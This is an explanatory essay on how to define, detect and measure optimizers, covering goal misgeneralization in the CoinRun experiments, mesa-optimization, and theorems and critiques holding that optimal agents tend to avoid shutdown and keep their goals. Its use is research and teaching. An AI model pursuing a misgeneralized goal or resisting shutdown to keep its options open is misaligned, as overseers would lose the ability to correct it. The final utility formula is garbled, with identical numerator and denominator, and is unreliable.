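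Filan argued against definitions that say a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be with the system absent or randomly scrambled. His first counterexample, a bottle cap, came from Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. A cap keeps water in a bottle much more reliably than no cap or a crumpled one would, so these definitions count it as an optimizer. Yudkowsky can exclude the cap because "a rigid object of this shape" describes it more simply than a goal does. Flint excludes it because the water starts and stays inside the bottle, so the target is no smaller than the basin. Also, if someone moves a water molecule outside, it has no tendency to return.

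Flint's reason also excludes some systems that probably should count. One reader described a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in one position for as long as possible, and which stops trying once somebody disturbs the pieces. Its target is also as large as its basin, although it might work hard to keep people away from the board. Another reader asked about a program that finds the minimum of a function in one step, by solving an equation. Its answer is as good as that of a program that improves an estimate step by step, but it has no running estimate to overwrite, so the perturbation test hardly applies.

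Filan's second example was his own liver. It would be odd to say that his liver optimizes his bank balance, even though he would die and earn nothing without it. It is also hard to think of anything else his liver could do that would make him much richer, and it is too complicated for a short mechanical description. Flint considers the whole person together with the economy to be the optimizing system. He declined to say which part of Filan does the optimizing, and compared the question to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

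A forecaster can learn more about what a system optimizes by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the system responds. If a thief empties Filan's bank account, Filan may take on more work, but his liver will carry on as before. His liver will respond if the composition of his blood changes. So it makes sense to use what his liver does to predict the state of his blood, but not his finances, except that he has to be alive to earn money.

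Filan's later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, describes an optimizer that such definitions miss. Filan imagines playing Go well and trying to win, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over and play even better if Filan starts to play badly or vanishes. Filan's side would therefore be more likely to win without him, so under those definitions he would count as an optimizer for losing.

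In this case, the assessment of Filan's efforts depends on the baseline. If the baseline is what would happen in his absence, his efforts seem to do harm. If it is random play with nobody to step in, winning is improbable and he deserves credit for it. Filan thought that Flint's definition handles the case, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent. But an experimenter who looked only at results would have trouble finding Filan's contribution, because even if she bribed him to lose, Shin would step in and Filan's side would win. She would have to look at the moves Filan chooses or at how he chooses them, which fits his view that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings.

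### Whether anything could count as an optimizer

For any series of events, someone can invent a preference ordering that ranks exactly those events first. Altair admitted that his own framework had this problem, because an observer can declare that a system was optimizing for whatever path it followed. By this reasoning, a rock optimizes for staying where it is, and every set of choices maximizes some utility function.

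The compression test answers the objection by counting the length of any goal an observer invents. An observer who says that a walker wanted to visit exactly the cells she visited, in that order, has to list them all, so his description is no shorter than the record itself. If he says instead that she wanted to do whatever she would have done from each starting cell, he needs a table with an entry for every cell. A real target can be described much more briefly than the behaviour it accounts for, and it must also predict what happens next. An observer who thought billiard balls were heading for one particular arrangement will be wrong if someone nudges a ball.

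The choice of search space is a harder problem. When one end of a metal bar is hot, heat spreads until the temperature is the same throughout. If an observer counts temperature profiles, a uniform one is a tiny target, and the bar reaches it from nearly any start. If he counts the ways the bar's atoms can share its energy, nearly all of them look uniform, so the target is almost as large as the whole space. Flint counted the second way when he said that the universe does not optimize for maximum entropy, or does so extremely weakly at most. The billiard table can be redescribed in a similar way. A reader pointed out that the balls always come to rest, so "all balls stationary" would do as a target.

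An observer can make a system appear to optimize just by changing its description. Suppose he adds ten irrelevant decimal digits to the description and stipulates that all of them become 0 after each step. The target is now 10 billion times smaller relative to the space of possible states, although the original system has not changed.

A baseline that includes what would have happened anyway removes this effect. The extra digits become 0 whether or not the walker is on the grid, so they add nothing to her optimization power. If the baseline instead treated all states as equally likely, the digits would add 33 bits. The metal bar has no separate optimizer to remove, so the observer has to choose the space based on what he wants to predict. Someone who wants to know whether the bar will burn his hand should count temperatures, but the mechanical test still applies, and the laws of heat flow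 predict the temperature throughout. Observers who choose different spaces can still reach different verdicts, so each should say which space he used, preferably before he sees the result.

### A test by Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues developed a way to calculate whether goals or mechanics better explain a system's behaviour. In their test world, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An observer records its moves and compares the hypothesis that it is a device, which reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule apart from errors, with the hypothesis that it is an agent, which chooses moves that lead to a goal.

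1. Calculate how probable the moves are for a device. Its next move can depend only on its last move (four possibilities) and on what is in the cell ahead (six), which makes 24 situations. With four possible responses to each, there are 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, different rules. To allow for errors, the calculation averages over all possible response probabilities in each situation.
2. Calculate how probable the moves are for an agent. Each balloon is a possible goal, and for each one the observer works out the best moves from every cell. The agent makes one of these with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The calculation averages over the four goals and all values of ε.
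3. Give both hypotheses a prior probability of one half and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

The averaging penalizes complicated explanations. Specifying one of four goals takes 2 bits, while specifying a device's rule takes at least 2 bits for every new situation the triangle meets. The table lists Orseau and colleagues' results as the number of bits needed to describe the moves under each hypothesis. Each bit of difference doubles the odds in favour of the shorter description.

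| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

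The direct route to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The wasteful route to the blue balloon favours an agent by almost 100,000 to 1, because that balloon is so hard to reach that even a wasteful route to it is stronger evidence of a goal. The rule "when facing a wall, turn right" explains the wall-follower's behaviour more simply than a desire to avoid walls does.

The result for the triangle that changes direction depends on whether the observer allows agents to switch goals. The figure of 43.7 bits assumes that they may occasionally do so. If each agent has to keep one goal throughout, the same moves take 132.9 bits, and describing the triangle as a device takes fewer. A triangle heading for an unmarked corner could also easily look like a device, because its goal would be missing from the list.

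The method gives the random triangle a 92 per cent probability of being a device, but only because it compares two hypotheses that both explain the moves poorly, and the device hypothesis is the better one. Treating each move as the roll of a four-sided die would take 2 bits per move, or 200 in all, which is fewer than either hypothesis needs. An observer who uses this method should therefore also compare both hypotheses with chance, as the compression test requires.

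### Later tests and their critics

Researchers still have no agreed definition of what such tests should measure. *Math for AI safety* (September 2026) lists "What is an agent?" among its questions and looks for definitions of goals and beliefs that are precise enough to measure them in an AI system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) takes a different approach from Orseau and colleagues. It uses only a system's outward behaviour and accepts that the same system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways, rather than sorting agents from non-agents.

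MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed that a decision is goal-directed towards a given utility function to the extent that someone can predict it well by supposing that it optimizes that function. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, offered a possible counterexample in which a mouse is in a maze with a black hole instead of cheese. The mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes, so random wandering looks the same as the best possible pursuit of black holes. They thought the definition might survive this example, depending on how one formalizes it. The case is easy if one compares the outcome with a baseline, because the mouse would have ended up in the black hole anyway.

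Their objection about other agents is more serious. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A good move for either mouse depends on what each expects of the other, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. Orseau and colleagues avoided this problem because their balloons don't move.

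Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure of it reflects how well a chosen model fits a system. Yudkowsky had already accepted something close to this when he called his criterion epistemic. This lack of objectivity is less of a problem for forecasting what a system will do than for defining an optimizer. Two observers who start with the same hypotheses and the same record will calculate the same odds, and they can find out from the triangle's next moves if they were both wrong.

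Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system can settle whether it is an optimizer. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a second program, called a probe, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learnt. The probe did no better than chance. They took this as a sign that networks can realize the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to recognize it. The experiment is narrow, however, since the networks were simple classifiers that sort points into two groups, and the probe had to tell two tasks apart rather than tell an optimizer from a system without a goal.

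## Working out what the system is aimed at

Once a forecaster has decided that a system is an optimizer, he needs to know which outcome it is heading for. Often his only evidence is what the system has done so far.

### Inferring a destination from three steps

Suppose a walker starts in the middle of a long corridor, with a café at the left end and a library at the right. An onlooker thinks she is equally likely to be heading for either. He also assumes that each step has an 80 per cent chance of being toward her destination and a 20 per cent chance of being away from it. She takes three steps to the right.

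| Steps so far | Probability of these steps if she wants the library | Probability if she wants the café | Probability that she wants the library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Right, right | 0.64 | 0.04 | 94.1% |
| Right, right, right | 0.512 | 0.008 | 98.5% |

Each step to the right is four times as probable if she is going to the library, so after three such steps the odds that she is going there are 4³ to 1, or 64 to 1. The onlooker can be 98.5 per cent sure of her destination, but only 79 per cent sure that her next step will be to the right, because she sometimes steps the wrong way.

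A step helps him only if it is more probable under one target than under the other. If the café and the library both lay to the right, watching her walk to the right would not help him tell which one she wanted, however many steps she took.

The onlooker has used the three steps to work out the target, so he can't also count them as successful predictions. *Measuring Optimization Power* counts only the evidence left over after inferring the target and the optimizer's strength as a test of the forecast. In the corridor, reporting three steps takes 3 bits if a coin decides each one. Someone who already knew that the walker wanted the library would need only 0.97 bits, saving 2.03. The onlooker starts with two candidates and needs 1.94 bits, so he loses almost half of that saving by having to infer the target. If he needs another 2 bits to state that she has a destination and an 80 per cent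 success rate, his total is about 1 bit more than the original 3. On average, he will have to watch three or four more steps to make up the difference.

An observer can also become confident about the target of something that has none. If the walker takes two steps right and one left, the onlooker should be 80 per cent sure she wants the library, assuming she has a destination. But those three steps have a probability of 0.08 if she is heading for one of the two destinations and 0.125 if she flips a coin at each step, so coin flips explain them better. The onlooker should name the target after the first few steps and score his forecast only on later ones.

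### Behaviour that fits opposite targets

An observer can always invent preferences that fit what a system did. In a comment on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson found it interesting that this seems to cause little trouble in practice. The onlooker in the corridor avoided this problem by considering only two destinations. He also assumed that most of the walker's steps were good. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed how much the inferred preferences depend on assumptions of that kind.

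They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour π:

p(R) = π.

The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the agent's behaviour, π. For any reward function the observer proposes, some planner will fit it to that behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

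The steps to the right in the corridor fit a walker who wants the library and usually steps toward it, but they fit equally well a walker who wants the café and usually steps away from it, perhaps because she is holding her map upside down. In general, if p and R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, because −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, and the two minus signs cancel.

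People often choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program, so by this measure a person's desires and their exact opposites are about equally simple. Some absurd accounts are among the simplest. In one, the person has no preferences and merely follows the rule π. In another, she values exactly the action she takes at each moment and looks no further ahead. A program for either account is little longer than one for π, and no account can have a much shorter program than π does, because anyone who has the planner and the reward function can compute π from them.

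A realistic account also has to identify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their preferences would have to quantify this effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued, but did not prove, that any such account is longer than the absurd ones. The compression test doesn't solve the problem, because if naming the library shortens the description of the walker's steps, the absurd accounts can use the same short description as their rule π.

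Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so he can predict her perfectly as long as her way of planning stays the same. The ambiguity about her goal matters when her planning changes. Suppose a walker in a corridor steps right, towards the library, either because she wants to go there or because she wants the café at the other end and is holding her map upside down. An observer can expect her to reach the library in both cases. But if a passer-by turns the map the right way up, the walker who wants the café will turn round. Anyone who wants to help her also has to know which end to take her to.

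To separate desires from mistakes, an observer has to add assumptions that he can't get from the behaviour itself. Each has a price.

| Added assumption | What the observer gains | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person always chooses the best action | Her choices reveal her target directly | He takes every mistake for a wish |
| She errs at random, and less often when an error would cost her more | Occasional mistakes cancel out | He takes repeated mistakes in one direction for wishes |
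| She has certain known biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards | He can correct for those biases | Any bias he has left out misleads him |
| Her target is stable and resembles that of others like her | He can use evidence from other occasions and other people | It gives little help with a new kind of system |
| He knows what the parts of her decision-making mechanism represent | He can look inside and see what she is trying to do | He has to find out what they represent |

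The onlooker in the corridor assumed that the walker's errors were random. If she wants the café but is reading her map upside down, watching her for longer will only make him more confident that she wants the library.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that most things worth describing as optimizers keep the same preferences long enough to be observed repeatedly, and that members of a class, such as humans, often have similar preferences. But even stable preferences can lead to choices that look inconsistent. Another commenter imagined a jailer who comes every few hours and offers a prisoner food, water or a good book. A sensible prisoner will not choose the same thing each time, and an observer who ignored hunger, thirst and boredom might conclude that he had no consistent goal.

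Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show what an observer might learn by looking inside an agent. Alice holds cards that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. A program for the first motive would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 50 per cent, while a program for the second would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below 50 per cent. An observer could tell which motive Alice has by reading her program, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest, but a brain has no variable names to read.

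### What training selects for and what the system pursues

Engineers who train a neural network know what they are selecting it for, because they choose the score that training improves. They may still not know what the resulting network pursues, or whether it pursues anything. What a system is selected for and what it pursues can differ in living things too. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, but some decide not to have children.

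*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside it. This definition is narrower than Yudkowsky's and Flint's because it depends on how the system works inside rather than on what it brings about. Training fits the definition because it searches through possible settings of a network for ones that score well. If the network it finds also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. They call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize its behavioural objective, whether or not the system runs a search.

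They give the example of an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Training rewards it for reaching a door, but an agent that headed for red things would earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the first kind of agent would go to the doors and the second to the red objects. Until then, an observer can't tell which target the agent has, however many training runs of the same kind he watches, just as the onlooker couldn't tell when the café and the library were both on the right.

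### The agent that ran past the coin

Experiments have produced agents of this sort. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. It got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

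This behaviour rules out the coin as the target but fits both "reach the wall" and "move right". To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. Another part of the network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Training had selected for getting coins but produced a critic that favoured the wall and a policy that moved right.

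The success rate alone would have been misleading, because an agent running to the right will often hit a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a replication with the same amount of training, the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learnt to avoid monsters and lava.

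Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more often when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got a similar result by spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level, after which the agent could also find coins elsewhere. Both changes worked because they added levels where getting the coin and running to the end required different moves. Without such levels, the agent may not even detect the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after it had made mistakes, and further tests suggested this state did not represent the coin at all.

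When more than one goal fits the training, a forecaster can't tell from the reward which one the agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although the training record gave equal reason to expect it to look for lines.

Agents like these are still optimizers in the behavioural sense. Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' test to simulated paths on a 20 by 20 grid. The test gave a 99.99 per cent probability that a path came from an agent when it led efficiently to where the goal had been during training, but only about 7 per cent when it came from a walker that knew one fixed route and otherwise wandered at random. A forecaster should treat pursuing the wrong target differently from wandering, because an agent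 with the wrong target can use all its skill to reach it. The experiments don't show that the CoinRun agent meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires an objective represented inside the system.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, gave a general reason to expect such gaps in his 2022 post "Reward is not the optimization target". During training, an algorithm uses the reward to strengthen whatever computations led to it. The finished network need not represent the reward or try to get more of it. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran right in levels where doing so earned nothing. A network could learn to pursue reward, but this would have to be shown for that particular network.

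In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that failures in such simple agents reveal much about more capable systems. One agent from the same experiments is rewarded only for opening chests but keeps gathering keys it doesn't need. Thorstad argues that any current language model can explain why this is a mistake. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. The refusal is good evidence that the model can identify what people want, but weaker evidence of what it is aimed at, because a system with a different target might give the same answer. To tell which target a system has, an observer would need to see how it acts when the targets call for different actions.

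### Forecasting when the target is unknown

A forecaster who can't identify a system's target may still predict intermediate results. Before anyone moved the coin, a forecaster couldn't have known whether the CoinRun agent was trying to reach the coin, reach the wall or just move right. They could still have predicted that it would avoid the enemies, because dying would prevent it from achieving any of these goals.

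*Optimization* applies the same reasoning to alien machinery found in space. Suppose the machinery's cables carry very large currents and turn out to be flexible, high-temperature superconductors. Such cables are extremely good at moving electricity from where it is generated to where it is needed, so whoever finds them can infer that a powerful optimizer was involved, even without knowing what the aliens used the electricity for.

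In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow examines the best-known version of this idea, which comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014). They argued that an intelligent agent with almost any final goal will probably try to survive, keep its goals unchanged, improve its own abilities and acquire resources. Bostrom also included developing better technology. This claim, known as instrumental convergence, plays a large part in forecasts that advanced AI will end in catastrophe.

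### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the claim for simplified environments. The environment has finitely many states, the agent's actions determine the probabilities of moving between them, and a reward function gives each state a value. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get reward from there:

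POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

- R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there.
- V*(s) is the total reward that an optimal agent would collect starting from s.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before.
- E is the average over possible reward functions.

If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay in a state for good or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

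A small example shows how the theorem applies to shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down or keep running and settle permanently in state A or state B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, A and B. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the best policy is to keep running. With 1,000 final states besides shutdown, the best policy would be to keep running under all but about one in a thousand of the possible assignments.

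The theorem generalizes this count to any two sets of long-run outcomes where the larger contains a relabelled copy of the smaller and the sets don't overlap in certain ways. For any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its values favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Since an agent can't leave the shutdown state, optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many such environments.

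The result covers only agents that behave optimally and care about their average reward over an unlimited future, so the rewards they collect on the way don't matter. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the analysis of power-seeking to nearly optimal policies. The theorem also counts every rearrangement equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Training with a reward function may not produce the optimal policies that the theorem describes. For example, the CoinRun agent's policy was far from optimal once the coin had moved.

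### Gallow's objection

Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom treats as one: that something would be useful to an agent that had it, and that the agent will rationally try to get it. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to gather resources. Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals. He has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

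To test the claim about what agents will pursue, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. Her satisfaction with each complete way the world could turn out is drawn independently, from distributions that are all symmetric around the same average. Two different acts always lead to different worlds, since the worlds differ at least in what Sia did. Gallow proves that in a single choice between two acts, such as surviving and shutting down, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

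He does find three biases when there are more options:

- **Less left to chance.** If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected value is an average over them and will rarely be extreme. An act with a predictable result is more likely to come out best. In one of his illustrations, the probabilities for three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
- **Keeping the same desires.** Sia is more likely than not to avoid changes to what she wants, as Bostrom expected.
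- **More choices later.** An early act that leaves more plans open is more likely to be part of the best plan.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even the bias toward keeping the same desires. They argue that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, because the agent doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it still has. This argument is about what rationality requires, so a forecaster would still expect a system that chooses plans by how well they serve its current goal to avoid changing that goal.

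In the shutdown example, the bias toward more choices gives the same answer as Turner and colleagues' count. If Sia can shut down, settle in A or settle in B, and knows exactly what each would bring, each plan has a one-third chance of being best, so she keeps running two times out of three. The two results differ when keeping options open also makes the future less predictable. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case at hand. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise finds some truth in the idea that agents will seek power, but thinks it may have limited use for prediction because an agent's options can't always be ranked.

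A reader complained that Gallow's models contained no actions resembling those on Bostrom's list, but Gallow's proof about pairs of acts covers any one-off choice, whatever the acts are. In a separate comment, Gallow described his assumptions about rationality as standard expected utility theory and suggested that critics object instead to how he distributes probabilities over Sia's desires. That objection is reasonable, because if every possible world gets an independent value, nobody can state a typical set of desires without listing the worlds one by one. An agent with such desires would rarely pass the compression test, so an observer would have little reason to call it an optimizer. Goals that people can state briefly, such as making as many paperclips as possible, give similar values to huge numbers of worlds, and many of these goals take time and materials to achieve.

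Fetching a quart of milk is also a goal that people can state briefly, and it requires very little. A forecaster therefore has to judge which brief goals a particular system is likely to have, and the system's training is usually better evidence of that than a count of all possible goals. The CoinRun agent's training left three plausible targets. All three required the agent to stay alive, but none gave it a reason to stay in the level after reaching the end.

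## Measuring how strongly a system optimizes

A forecaster who knows what a system is aimed at still has to estimate how well it can hit the target. Yudkowsky's proposal, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, is to ask how improbable such a good result would be without the system. The observer adds up the baseline probabilities of the outcome reached and of every outcome ranked at least as high, then takes the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal. If p is the baseline and x the outcome reached, the optimization power in bits is

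OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y),

where the sum covers every outcome y that ranks at least as high as x. A result that a random draw would match or beat once in a million has 19.9 bits. Each further bit halves the chance of doing as well by luck.

### Ten coins

Suppose someone wants as many heads as possible from ten coins and ends up with nine. Ten fair coins can land in 1,024 equally likely ways. Ten of these have nine heads and one has ten, so 11 are at least as good as the result, which gives log₂(1,024/11), or 6.5 bits of optimization. But if the coins are weighted to land heads 90 per cent of the time, the chance of nine or more heads is 73.6 per cent, and the same result gives only 0.44 bits.

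| Heads reached | Bits if the coins are fair | Bits if they land heads 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.52 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 0.02 |

Anyone who says that a system exerts 6.5 bits therefore has to say what would have happened without it.

The measure also counts some luck as optimization. Because it never falls below zero, ten fair coins left as they land score about 1.1 bits on average, and once in 1,024 tosses they score 10. Yudkowsky's remedy is to grade the plan instead of the outcome, using the share of all possible plans whose expected result is at least as good. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor plan even when it leads to the very improbable outcome of winning. This method works only if the observer can judge plans well. *Optimization* warns that an observer will underestimate a mind that understands the situation better than he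 does. He should suspect this if the mind's plans keep turning out better than he expected.

### Choosing the baseline

For the drive to the airport, the baseline was a driver who turns at random. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures*, a 2023 post on the theory of such measures, quoted the objection that this baseline doesn't match Yudkowsky's actual beliefs. He expects to reach the airport whichever way his friend turns, because he trusts his friend to find a way. To construct the baseline, he has to ignore his friend's competence while keeping everything else he knows about the city. He can do that only if he has already identified his friend as the optimizer, so the measure is better for checking a suspected optimizer than for finding one.

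A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an earlier post in the same series, objected that the measure seems to depend on what the observer can predict. Filan had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's criterion for an optimizer. Altair replied that the measure is of how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, which someone who can predict the system can still work out.

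Another reader pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A baseline that counts all possible states equally misses this difference. A baseline that assigns tacos a lower probability in deserts captures it, but then most of the problem is working out the default probabilities. Altair's reply doesn't remove this difficulty, and observers who disagree about what would have happened otherwise will get different numbers.

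The baseline can be what a person could achieve instead of a random outcome. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, people tend to judge a solution against what they could do without effort. Ten coins showing heads has 10 bits relative to a random toss, but it doesn't impress people because anyone can turn over the coins that show tails. Relative to an ordinary person who wants heads, the same result has almost no bits. This baseline is useful for forecasting whether a system will outdo people, and the random one for forecasting whether it will do anything at all.

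### Trials, time and resources

Tossing ten fair coins together until at least nine show heads takes about 93 tosses on average, and getting all ten takes 1,024. The formula doesn't count these attempts, so a commenter on *Optimization* objected that the best algorithm by this measure is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best.

Stuart Armstrong responded to this objection in a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, arguing that the measure already includes resources indirectly because it is based on what a system achieves. An AI that will be smashed in a year, before its exhaustive search finishes, achieves nothing and scores zero. His opponent replied that ten minutes of search and ten years of search would then get different scores. Armstrong accepted this, since the score applies to a particular system, including its program, hardware and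 power supply, rather than to an abstract algorithm.

Armstrong's version is the useful one for forecasting outcomes, since a slow search on an enormous computer can still reach its target. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and called intelligence "efficient optimization". Turning over the tails gets ten heads in five moves on average, or 2 bits per move. Tossing all ten coins until they all land heads gets the same 10 bits at about 0.01 bits per toss. By this standard Yudkowsky considered evolution stupid, because human engineers use far less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species, although they still couldn't build a butterfly. A summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* gives another possible divisor, the amount of optimization that somebody had already put into the system.

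A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* argued that dividing optimization by the resources used makes sense only for intermediate goals. Something is a resource if using it for one goal leaves less for another. An agent that uses everything it has on its ultimate goal has no other goal to save resources for, so its efficiency doesn't matter.

Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". When Hanson remarked that wealth and power also let people achieve improbable goals, Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with bits of optimization in any one domain. A program that only plays chess can have great optimization power in chess but none elsewhere.

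The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard a problem is to solve. A reader of Armstrong's post compared subtraction with finding variable values that make a logical formula true. The numbers and the formula can be chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either task. A pocket calculator would then score as many bits as a program that could solve very hard logic problems. Yudkowsky replied to a similar complaint by saying that difficulty depends on who is searching, because a problem that one mind solves with a short program may defeat another. He wanted to measure the size of the target, and thought that any measure of impressiveness would have to be more complicated.

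### Evidence for an optimizer

Yudkowsky wrote that his measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", and that highly optimized results are therefore strong evidence for an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a common mistake with p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. To infer an optimizer, an observer needs to compare how probable the actual result is with and without one.

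The chance of exactly nine heads from ten fair coins is 1 in 102. A clumsy optimizer that gets each coin right 90 per cent of the time produces exactly nine heads in 38.7 per cent of cases, so this result favours it over chance by about 40 to 1. An observer who had given it a prior probability of one in a thousand should now give it about 4 per cent. If the suspected optimizer never makes a mistake, nine heads rules it out, although the result still has 6.5 bits because the chance of nine or more heads from fair coins is 1 in 93. In the commenter's example, the optimizer is known to exert at least 100 bits, so a 10-bit result is evidence against it.

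### How much better one outcome is than another

In 2012, Armstrong objected mainly that the measure shows how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. He would not fear an AI whose solution was ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One reader thought this was a strength of the measure, because it shows that the problem leaves little room for improvement. If half of all solutions are at least 99 per cent as good as the best, one bit of optimization is enough to find one, and another hundred bits can hardly improve the result.

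The complaint is harder to answer when results are uncertain. In June 2012 Armstrong considered eight equally likely outcomes, ranked from worst to best. Reaching the best counts as 3 bits of optimization, the second-best 2 and the fourth-best 1. An even chance of the best or the fourth-best therefore averages 2 bits, the same as a guarantee of the second-best. But if the best outcome is worth ten trillion points and the others only a few, the gamble is far better. If the top two are both worth about ten trillion, the guarantee is almost twice as good as the gamble. The bits are the same in both cases because the ranking is the same.

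To choose between such gambles, one needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Altair considers this a requirement for agents but not for optimization in general. Natural selection, for example, involves no weighing of gambles; mutations happen and some of the mutants die. He said he had never needed to put weights on the ordering. The 2024 post *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* found that a ranking alone is also awkward for results that change over time. An observer can pick out the worst moment, the median or some other quantile, but the ranking gives no basis for choosing among them.

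### Measures that use utility

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which Matt MacDermott wrote with a colleague, tried to extend Yudkowsky's measure to utilities. The difficulty is that utility has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every outcome's utility, or doubling them all, leaves the same preferences, so neither change should affect the measure. MacDermott and his colleague therefore counted utility from the worst outcome, whose utility is u_min:

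OP(x) = −log₂ [Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_min) / Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_min)].

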